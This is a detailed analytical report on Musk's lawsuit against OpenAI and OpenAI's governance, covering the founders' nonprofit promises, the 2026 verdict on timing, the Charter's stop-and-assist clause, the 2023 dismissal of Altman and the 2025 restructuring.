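By OpenAI's account, Musk then asked for firmer commitments. In early October, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to give him two more board seats, agree not to quit for some time, and sign a promise not to recruit colleagues away. In Schelling's terms, these were commitment devices. Brockman and Sutskever considered them but never agreed, because they doubted a nonprofit could raise enough money and worried that Musk could still start a competitor.

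Their refusal is weaker evidence against them because the rights would have belonged to Musk rather than the public, and the two men had just refused to let him control the lab. They could have offered to bind themselves another way, such as by giving independent directors a veto over any conversion, but the published notes do not mention anyone making such an offer.

In January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit", because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". Musk had used the same expression on the September call, when he said it was vital not to lose the moral high ground in the move away from a nonprofit. Both men valued the nonprofit's reputation for its usefulness, much as Sutskever had valued openness for recruitment. That supports the sceptics a little, since people abandon what they value for its usefulness when it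 stops being useful. But Brockman also gave Musk a practical reason to expect OpenAI to stay a nonprofit. The words "try our best" are more revealing, because they promised only an effort.

That month, according to OpenAI, Musk briefly supported a plan to raise $10 billion by selling a new cryptocurrency, which would have required a for-profit subsidiary. By the end of January he had turned against it and said the lab was certain to fail against Google. He resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 but agreed to continue donating and advising.

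### Two readings of Brockman's journal

The most disputed evidence in the case is what Brockman wrote from 6 November 2017 onward. After breakfast with Sutskever, he recorded their conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". Later in the entry he wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and then that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

Musk's lawyers read this as a confession. Brockman and Altman had told Musk in September that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, but six weeks later Brockman privately preferred a company. He wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also predicted that, if they converted without Musk, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he noted that they had been thinking of switching to a for-profit and that "it would be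 nice to be making the billions".

Gonzalez Rogers held in January 2026 that a jury could accept this interpretation, writing that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". OpenAI had asked her to decide the case without a trial, and a judge considering such a request must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing it. She did not decide whether Musk's interpretation was correct.

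According to OpenAI, Brockman was deciding what he could honestly tell Musk. He and Sutskever had not yet answered Musk's demand that they "commit", and Brockman concluded that he should not agree, because if he later wanted a for-profit, he would have lied. The longer extract gives this version some support. Right after the line about a lie, Brockman drafted what they should say instead, that they had concerns and wanted to "see the fundraising landscape". He estimated that they would need at most $150 million for 2018. He then ranked a B-corp under a suitable control structure as their best option, a nonprofit with plenty of funding second, and quitting to do their own thing third. Sutskever had said the same day that he could be "made happy in the non-profit world".

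OpenAI's explanation fits the sentence about a lie better than Musk's does. Someone planning to deceive a donor has little reason to write that he can't say something because it would be false. But Musk's explanation fits the prediction about honesty better. OpenAI maintains that Musk and his staff knew of the preference for a B-corp, and if they did, it is hard to see why Brockman thought Musk could correctly accuse him of hiding it. Brockman may have been imagining a future in which he and his colleagues really had deceived Musk. OpenAI also chose which extracts to publish and left out part of the middle of the entry, so its version isn't complete either.

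On both readings, Brockman thought a commitment would bind him. Either he avoided making one because he would have had to keep it, or he knew he was wronging Musk by pretending to have made one. Someone who thought promises to donors meant nothing could have just said "we're committed" as the easy way to restart Musk's payments. This is evidence against the cruder version of the sceptics' claim, that the founders gave promises no thought at all.

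However, Brockman's stated worry was about wronging Musk. He wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert without him. Nothing in the published extracts suggests that he thought a conversion with Musk's consent would wrong anyone else. Yet other donors had supplied 30% of the cash, going by Musk's complaint at the time that he had supplied 70%, and researchers had taken jobs at what they understood to be a charity. By November 2017, OpenAI had publicly presented itself as a nonprofit for two years, but Brockman was writing as if he had not yet committed to keeping it one.

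### Kevin Scott's question about the donors

In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about a plan for a commercial venture in AI training hardware and related services. When Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, shared the plan internally, Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, replied that he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about it. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that its leaders could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

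Scott's email shows how a well-informed executive at another company understood OpenAI's public promises. He took them to mean that donors' money would not be used to build a closed business, and he expected the donors to have understood them the same way. The email can't show what the founders intended, because Scott had no part in their private talks, but if they meant something looser, their audience had not realised it.

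The timing is awkward for Altman and Brockman, because Altman approached Microsoft only two months after Brockman's assurance that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI points out that before Musk quit, it had told him it was working on a new way to raise funds without a public offering. Musk therefore knew that something was coming, but he could not have known from this description that it was a commercial venture.

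Microsoft invested $1 billion the following year despite Scott's doubts. Gonzalez Rogers later cited his email as one reason a jury could find that Microsoft had known OpenAI's leaders were breaching a duty to donors, and she let that part of Musk's case against Microsoft go to trial.

### When a donation creates a charitable trust

Musk's main claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI's leaders had breached it. Under the California rule that Gonzalez Rogers applied, a charitable trust requires a donor who shows an intention to create it, some property, and a charitable purpose. Because the intention that counts is the donor's, a court could have found that Musk created a trust without deciding whether Altman and Brockman were sincere when they took his money.

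The property was Musk's roughly $38 million, including payments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017. Some earlier court papers used a higher total, and Courthouse News reported $45 million in March 2025.

The parties argued most about the purpose. When someone gives money to a charity for its general purposes, the charity owns it outright and no separate trust arises, but the law treats a gift to a hospital specifically for medical research as a trust for research. OpenAI argued that Musk's donations were general gifts. Musk testified before the trial that he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

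OpenAI replied that a donor can't create a trust merely by asking a charity to do what it already does. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, reasoning that a gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust even though the hospital already does that research. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had set the two conditions.

The founders' early emails support the condition about nonprofit status, since Altman proposed in 2015 that a foundation own the technology. The condition about open source is much harder to believe, because when Sutskever told Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI would become less open, Musk answered "Yup."

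OpenAI also disputed Musk's right to sue. Until 1964, only the state attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in a trust, such as its trustees. In 2005 a California appeal court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over the terms of a gift for a professorship in surgery. Since 2012, the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law that judges often follow, has listed donors among those who may sue, though its 1959 predecessor excluded them.

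OpenAI also objected that Musk had not given it the money directly. He had paid first through Y Combinator's charitable arm and later through donor-advised funds. Someone who pays into such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but may still recommend which charities should receive it. OpenAI argued that by giving this way, Musk had given up any say over how the money was used. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument because the funds had followed Musk's advice, and because a contrary ruling would make a large share of charitable trusts harder to enforce.

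A written agreement could have named the conditions, defined what "remain a nonprofit" allowed, and given Musk a contractual right to sue. Without one, his lawyers had to reconstruct the terms from emails and social media posts. At a hearing in February 2025, the judge asked why Musk had given so much without a contract. His lawyer Marc Toberoff said the relationship with Altman was "built on trust", and she replied that it was a lot of money to hand over "on a handshake", Fortune (2025) reported. Geeta Kohli Tewari, who teaches business law at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor cannot control whether a nonprofit converts.

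The missing contract is also evidence about what Musk intended, as well as Altman and Brockman. Musk was an experienced investor with lawyers, but he did not ask for a written contract. He may have trusted his friends. He may also have wanted to keep his own options open, since before the launch he had suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit.

### A "toss-up" in March 2025

Musk first asked the court to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company while the case was pending. To get this order, he had to show that he would probably win. On 4 March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused, because she considered it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed.

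*A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the judge at length giving reasons on both sides. She called the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence anyone had sought Musk's donations on the basis of such commitments. She wrote that Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. But she also cited evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

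Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) reported that the judge also agreed that serious harm occurs when a nonprofit uses the public's money to fund its own conversion into a for-profit. She offered a fast trial on the trust claim. Some commentators concluded that she favoured Musk on the substance and doubted only his right to sue. But the forum post's pseudonymous writer, who says they are not a lawyer, noticed that the judge had accepted Musk's right to sue for the time being. Her remarks about the public interest were all conditional on "if a trust was created". In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), Stanford's Grundfest likewise understood her to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence.

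The January 2026 order supports this more cautious reading. Gonzalez Rogers confirmed that Musk could sue, but after ten more months of litigation and the discovery of Brockman's journal, she still left it for trial to decide whether the promise existed and whether he had attached any terms to his donations.

### The fraud claim Musk dropped

Musk also accused Altman and Brockman of fraud, a claim that bore much more directly on whether they were sincere. Under California law, someone who makes a promise implies that he intends to keep it. If he has no such intention, he has misstated a fact about his own mind, and a listener who lost money by reasonably relying on the promise can sue. A jury deciding this claim would have had to determine what the two men intended when they reassured Musk.

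OpenAI argued that Musk could not have relied on the assurances, because he testified that in 2017 he had begun to suspect he was "being swindled" and had stopped his quarterly payments. It also argued that most of his money had arrived before anyone reassured him. Musk gave just under $10 million, roughly a quarter of the total, after he left the board, so the assurances can't have prompted the rest. Gonzalez Rogers sent the claim to trial anyway. She thought his later payments might show that he had believed his co-founders, and that the timing of his donations affected how much he had lost rather than whether he could sue.

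On 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, the judge allowed Musk to drop his fraud claims to "streamline" the case, according to Fortune (2026). This left two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the trial would no longer require a finding on whether the founders had lied. Musk's lawyers may have thought fraud too difficult to prove, or a distraction from a stronger argument. Even a fraud verdict would have mostly concerned what the founders told Musk in late 2017 and early 2018, not what they intended when they founded the lab.

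### What the witnesses said about the promise

Musk testified for three days and told jurors that the case was very simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity", as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Altman and OpenAI maintained that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he had sued because he couldn't control the company. Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control artificial general intelligence, "no matter how good their intents are".

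Altman also accused Musk of breaking promises, saying he had abandoned the others and put the company in a very difficult position. Both men thus claimed to have relied on the other's word. Musk's lawyers questioned Brockman about his "morally bankrupt" entry, and Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

The two sides were arguing about slightly different promises. Musk complained that the for-profit had become "the main thing", Michigan Public (2026) reported. He did not claim that OpenAI could never have a commercial arm. His lawyer Steven Molo compared the for-profit to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt could answer that OpenAI was still a nonprofit, because the original charity still existed and held a large share of the business.

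"Remain a nonprofit" could mean that OpenAI would never have a for-profit arm, that the nonprofit would always be in charge, or merely that the nonprofit would continue to exist. The founders never chose between these meanings in writing, which left OpenAI room to restructure without clearly breaking the promise. Musk added to the ambiguity on the September 2017 call by asking only that the nonprofit survive "in some form".

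### The verdict of 18 May 2026

Nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had waited too long to sue. The instructions on the verdict form required them to stop there, so they never considered whether a trust existed, or whether Altman and Brockman had breached it or unjustly enriched themselves.

The jury was advisory, meaning that it gave the judge an opinion but she made the decision. Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims, along with the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

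Musk had filed the case on 5 August 2024. Under the filing deadlines, his trust claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrongs before August 2021. The cutoff for his unjust enrichment claim was August 2022. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives November 2021 for a third claim, presumably the one against Microsoft. Musk said the breach was not complete until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, or at least that he was unaware of it until then. OpenAI answered that he had stopped direct donations in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019.

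The documents gave jurors good reason to think Musk knew earlier. Altman sent him a draft term sheet for the for-profit in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk did not reply to either. When the news came out, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm". In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. But Altman seems not to have told him how high the limit on investors' profits was, or that OpenAI had moved nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

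His silence in 2018 and 2019 is also moderate evidence that he did not then consider a for-profit subsidiary a breach in itself. In September 2017 he had objected fiercely to funding a start-up in disguise. If he had believed the others had promised not to create any for-profit arm, he would probably have objected again when the term sheet arrived, though he may not have read it closely.

Both sides overstated the result. Savitt told reporters that the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts", and that the decision was substantive rather than technical. Jurors did reject Musk's account of when he learned of the harm, but they made no finding on his account of the promise. Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that the only question was when they did it. No one had found that they did. Some news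 reports also misstated the result. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* states that the jury rejected Musk's claims that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding principles.

Musk lost because he waited until 2024 to sue, so the verdict does not show that the promise was never enforceable. He had the money, the lawyers and, according to the judge, the right to sue. People who gave less, or who joined the lab because it was a nonprofit, would have found it far harder to bring the same case. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the clearest authority to challenge OpenAI's conversion. But in the proceedings that led to the March 2025 ruling, California's asked to leave the case after Musk tried to add that office to it, and Delaware's filed a brief without suing.

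### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would have difficulty because when he learned of the harm is a question of fact, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Appeals courts seldom overturn a trial court's factual findings. An advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, Northwestern law professor Shari Diamond explained in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), so the Ninth Circuit would review the judge's own decision.

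A party can usually appeal only when the whole case is over, and Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending after the trial. On 19 May 2026 Musk asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, so that he could appeal immediately. The latest account, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, cites court filings up to 10 August 2026. By then the judge had not entered that judgment and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Nobody appears to have reported an appeal since. Musk's company xAI has taken a separate trade-secrets case against OpenAI to the Ninth Circuit, and headlines sometimes conflate the two cases.

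On 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge from Alabama, to mediate. The mediation covers every claim without a final judgment, so the parties could still settle the dispute over the nonprofit promise in private. If Musk appeals and wins on timing, a trial court will have to take up the questions the jurors left blank.

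## The OpenAI Charter and the board meant to enforce it

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. It was a short web page listing the principles OpenAI would follow in pursuing its mission, and it had little if any legal force on its own. But in 2019 OpenAI wrote the Charter into the contracts of a new for-profit company, and in 2025 two state attorneys general included it in the terms on which they let that company restructure. The Charter also contains a promise, very unusual for a technology company, to stop competing with a rival and help it instead.

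### Duties and escape clauses

OpenAI begins the Charter with its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It will try to build AGI itself, but will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve that outcome. The Charter then sets out four principles.

| Principle | What OpenAI promises | What leaves it room to depart |
|---|---|---|
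| Broadly distributed benefits | To use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and to minimise conflicts of interest | "Unduly" has no definition, and OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources" |
| Long-term safety | To do the research needed to make AGI safe, and to stop competing with a careful project that is close to building AGI | OpenAI leaves the details to later agreements and does not say who decides |
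| Technical leadership | To stay at the cutting edge of AI | This principle is itself a reason to keep competing |
| Cooperative orientation | To cooperate with other institutions and provide public goods, including most of its research | OpenAI expects safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing |

OpenAI was more candid about openness in its April 2018 Charter than in anything it had published at its launch. Sutskever had told his colleagues in January 2016 that the lab would become less open, and in the Charter OpenAI said publicly that it expected to publish less. It still did not mention that openness helped it recruit.

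The most legal-sounding sentence in the Charter is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, and normally that person can sue if the fiduciary fails. Humanity can't sue, but under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general could therefore enforce a duty of this kind, but her authority came from nonprofit law and would have existed without the Charter.

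The Charter's principle on technical leadership works against its promise of restraint. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI (2025) quoted those words in a letter to California's attorney general defending its plan to restructure. A lab could have cited the Charter to justify either raising billions to stay ahead or stepping aside for a rival.

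### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI wrote in the Charter that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

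People often call this the stop-and-assist or merge-and-assist clause. OpenAI's wording, "we commit", is firm, but almost everything else in the clause is open to interpretation. The two-year test is only an example of a possible trigger. OpenAI does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", or say who would judge whether a rival qualifies or estimate the rival's chances. In practice OpenAI would decide, which since 2019 has meant the nonprofit's board, because it controls the company.

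The rival must also come close to building AGI "before we do". Suppose OpenAI put a careful competitor's chance of building AGI within two years at 60% and its own at 55%. OpenAI could argue that it was just as close and that the clause did not apply. Yet the clause was supposed to prevent two labs from racing side by side. The promise is clearest when OpenAI has fallen well behind and has less to lose by giving up.

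There is some evidence that OpenAI meant its promise to help a rival, although a founder who never intended to keep it could have made it with little risk in 2018, when AGI seemed distant. No donor or recruit is known to have demanded the promise, and OpenAI kept repeating it after it had investors to worry about. OpenAI (2019) announced that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing. In February 2023, a month after Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as part of a structure meant to keep its incentives aligned with a good outcome.

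The best private evidence points the other way. According to a New Yorker account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to keep the merge-and-assist clause, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal with Microsoft was closing, Amodei discovered that a new provision let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. When Amodei confronted him, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled.

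If Amodei's account is accurate, OpenAI was prepared to give an investor a veto over its promise about three months after telling the public it would merge at investors' expense. But Amodei runs OpenAI's main competitor and was recalling events from years earlier, and the judge's summary of the 2019 Microsoft agreements, published by FindLaw, does not mention a veto over mergers. The account is also evidence that at least one senior person at OpenAI took the clause seriously enough to rank it above every other safety demand.

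No lab appears to have announced that the clause's condition has been met. In September 2026, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, closed a briefing on its GPT-6 Astra model with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. If he is right, OpenAI did not fall behind and has nobody to assist. OpenAI could also argue that no rival is safe enough to qualify. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. His remark applies to OpenAI too, but the clause requires only the rival to be safe.

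OpenAI defined AGI more carefully when money depended on it. Tech Trenches, relaying press reports, writes that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. In April 2026 the two companies changed their revenue-sharing terms so that payments no longer depended on technological progress. OpenAI does not appear to have written a comparable test for the Charter.

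Competition law has become another obstacle. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) recounts in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built the complaint from the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The allegations are unproven, but a signed agreement to stop competing with Anthropic would give such plaintiffs a much clearer agreement to challenge. This was a smaller concern in 2018, when OpenAI was a charity that sold nothing.

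### Writing the Charter into a company

OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. It said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure let it raise so much while serving the mission. Investors and employees would receive a return up to a limit, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

The Charter acquired legal force when OpenAI created the new company. OpenAI wrote that the company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the Charter's aims, and that investors and employees all signed agreements accepting this "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Their paperwork began with a large purple box highlighting this term. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that later opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quoted a passage of the company's operating agreement under which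 the Charter's principles and the duty to the mission "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

OpenAI also tried to keep financial interests from swaying the board. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the company at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. The board then had eight members, of whom Brockman, Sutskever and Altman were employees. Altman had taken no direct equity, so the voting rule presumably did not exclude him.

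These terms were much stronger than a pledge on a web page, but they mostly protected the company from its investors. An investor who sued OpenAI for putting safety ahead of profit would probably lose, but the terms gave members of the public no new right to sue if they thought it had done the opposite. OpenAI also reserved some freedom to change the structure, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

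Still, investors gave up the usual power to sue over lost profits or replace the management, and some would have refused. The draft announcement Altman sent Musk that month described investors as clear that "they should never expect a profit". A founder who did not take the Charter seriously would have had little reason to make fundraising harder by putting it at the front of every contract. But the same terms also kept OpenAI's founders free of shareholder control, much as Google's share structure had done for its founders.

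### The cap and what the nonprofit gave up

The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return $1 billion before the nonprofit received anything from it. Very few investments do that well, so the cap cost investors little unless OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. OpenAI said it expected to exceed the cap if it succeeded, creating "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe them.

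The public announcement gave no total for the cap. In the later lawsuit, OpenAI's representative testified that it was "north of $250 billion", and that the company had to reach it before sharing residual returns with the nonprofit, according to the court order on FindLaw. The cap therefore gave the public little unless OpenAI was extremely successful. Investors and staff could have received all of the money if the company had distributed $200 billion, while up to $750 billion could have gone to the nonprofit if it had distributed $1 trillion.

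OpenAI kept its promise to set lower multiples for later rounds. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 for the right to as much as $20 billion, or 20 times its money. Its later investments were capped at six times, with up to $12 billion for the $2 billion it invested in 2021 and up to $60 billion for the $10 billion it invested in 2023. But the 2023 cap was to grow by 20% a year from January 2025. After four increases it would exceed $120 billion, so it would barely limit a patient investor's return.

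OpenAI moved all of the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. The 2019 announcement said that the company employed "most of our staff" and did not mention the intellectual property. The nonprofit kept control of the company and ran some educational and policy programmes, but it no longer employed anyone who could continue the research if the company's staff refused its orders.

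In February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman shared plans with Microsoft to restructure the company. One objective was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit is the legal problem that arises when a charity's activities enrich individuals. The obvious remedies are to limit the enrichment or, as OpenAI was considering, to separate the charity from the business. The plans are good evidence that by 2022 Altman saw the nonprofit's control as something he could negotiate away, but they don't show that he thought so in 2018 or 2019.

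### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's directors used their power for the first time on Friday 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Altman. Four of the six directors voted for the dismissal, namely Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned.

The board clearly had the legal power to dismiss Altman. The directors elected one another, no shareholder could vote them out, and Microsoft had no seat on the board, although it had agreed to invest about $13 billion. Fortune (2023), citing Axios, reported that Nadella learned of the dismissal a minute before the public did. In June of that year, Altman had described the arrangement as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg that the board could fire him and that this was important.

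The directors could dismiss a chief executive but had no way to make employees work for his replacement. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned, including Sutskever, who now regretted his vote. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined as new directors.

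The threat was credible because Microsoft could provide almost everything the staff needed. It already supplied OpenAI's computing and held broad rights to its technology. If the staff had left, the nonprofit's directors would still have had the right to control OpenAI, but the company would have had few researchers, perhaps few customers, and would have lost most of its value.

The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, argued in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that the staff wanted Altman back because "they all have an interest in the for-profit", and that moving every employee there had left few people to stand up for the nonprofit. Some may have admired Altman or thought the directors were wrecking the company for no stated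 reason. Whatever their motives, the agreements they had signed in favour of the Charter did not help the board, because those agreements stopped employees from objecting if the company put the mission ahead of their shares, but not from resigning.

During those days the directors also approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, according to press reports citing people briefed on the talks. He declined both. The proposed merger with a safety-focused rival is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to what the Charter describes, but nobody has reported that the directors invoked the clause. They were also looking for a way out of a crisis, and Anthropic was not known to be close to AGI.

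### Two accounts of the dismissal

Toner said the decision "was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", in a statement quoted by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. She gave examples in a May 2024 podcast, saying that Altman had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its release or about his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. That month, she and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

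In March 2024, OpenAI published its summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The reviewers found that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between him and the directors, and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full review, and the new board that received it had taken office as part of the deal to bring Altman back.

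These accounts differ less than they seem to. Toner complained mainly that the board couldn't oversee Altman properly, which is a kind of breakdown in trust. She did not claim that the directors had discovered a dangerous model. The November events therefore tested the board's control of the company, which every other promise in the Charter depended on, rather than OpenAI's willingness to hold back a product or step aside for a rival.

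Public Citizen concluded that the nonprofit had become the "subordinate partner", because its directors had lost their seats for doing their job. That fairly describes who had more power by the end of the week. It is weaker evidence that the founders designed the board as a façade, since a board with no real power could not have dismissed the chief executive. In 2019 the founders gave the directors a legal right, but at the same time moved the people and technology that would have made it effective into the company.

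Altman's February 2022 plan shows that the idea of restructuring OpenAI predates his removal and return, although Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the restructuring to those events. But his dismissal gave investors a strong reason to want it, and within three days Nadella was asking for changes to OpenAI's governance because "surprises are bad".

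### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would become a separate charity working in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain quoted the plan and noted that the charity's work would have had no explicit connection to AI safety. The plan would have ended the nonprofit board's power over the company and made the Charter's stop-and-assist promise very hard to enforce.

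OpenAI abandoned the plan in May 2025 under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own financial adviser. Her office says OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by her and Rob Bonta of California. In October 2025, both officials agreed not to object to a revised plan that keeps the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, the foundation received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years.

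| | Capped-profit company, 2019 | Public benefit corporation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What comes before profit | The mission and the Charter, on every question | The mission, on questions of safety and security |
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit's board controls the company directly | The nonprofit's board appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Uncapped, with the nonprofit holding about 26% |
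| Special powers for the attorneys general | None beyond general charity law | Advance notice, regular meetings and, in California, a signed agreement |

The California Attorney General (2025) set out the state's terms in a memorandum signed with OpenAI on 27 October. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and may attend the company's board meetings only as an observer.

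The memorandum gives Bonta's office rights that general charity law did not. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a reduction in its own right to appoint directors. Senior staff must be available to the attorney general every quarter. The office therefore no longer has to wait for a donor like Musk to uncover this information through a lawsuit.

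But the attorney general could not veto a decision by the nonprofit's directors to give up the special shares that let them choose the company's board. The memorandum expressly leaves that decision to the directors. The attorney general would have three weeks' notice in which to persuade them otherwise or ask a court to stop them. Not For Private Gain cites Jennings's statement that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

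Delaware's conditions require the company to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. In California, the company must publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles it "will use". Whitmer counts keeping the stop-and-assist promise among the negotiation's gains. However, the memorandum does not list a change to the Charter among the events that require 21 days' notice, and neither official defined the promise's vague terms. If a careful rival came close to AGI, the stronger argument for stopping might be that whether to keep racing is a safety question, on which the company's directors are not allowed to consider profit.

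Critics disagree about how much of the 2019 protection survived. Campaigners at Not For Private Gain had warned during the negotiations that the new company's directors would no longer have a primary duty to the mission and the Charter, and the final terms restored that duty only for safety and security. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* argues that the new measures are weaker than the old control, under which decisions were in theory free of profit pressure. It also quotes a condition that most of the company's directors must be independent, but notes that the company's own board decides who qualifies. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the result was better than he had expected, because the attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit directors' legal duty to the mission.

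The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Public Citizen's Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit had tried to assert its authority once, in 2023, and failed because the researchers could leave. They still can under the new terms, but directors who overruled the company in future would have two state officials with an interest in backing them.

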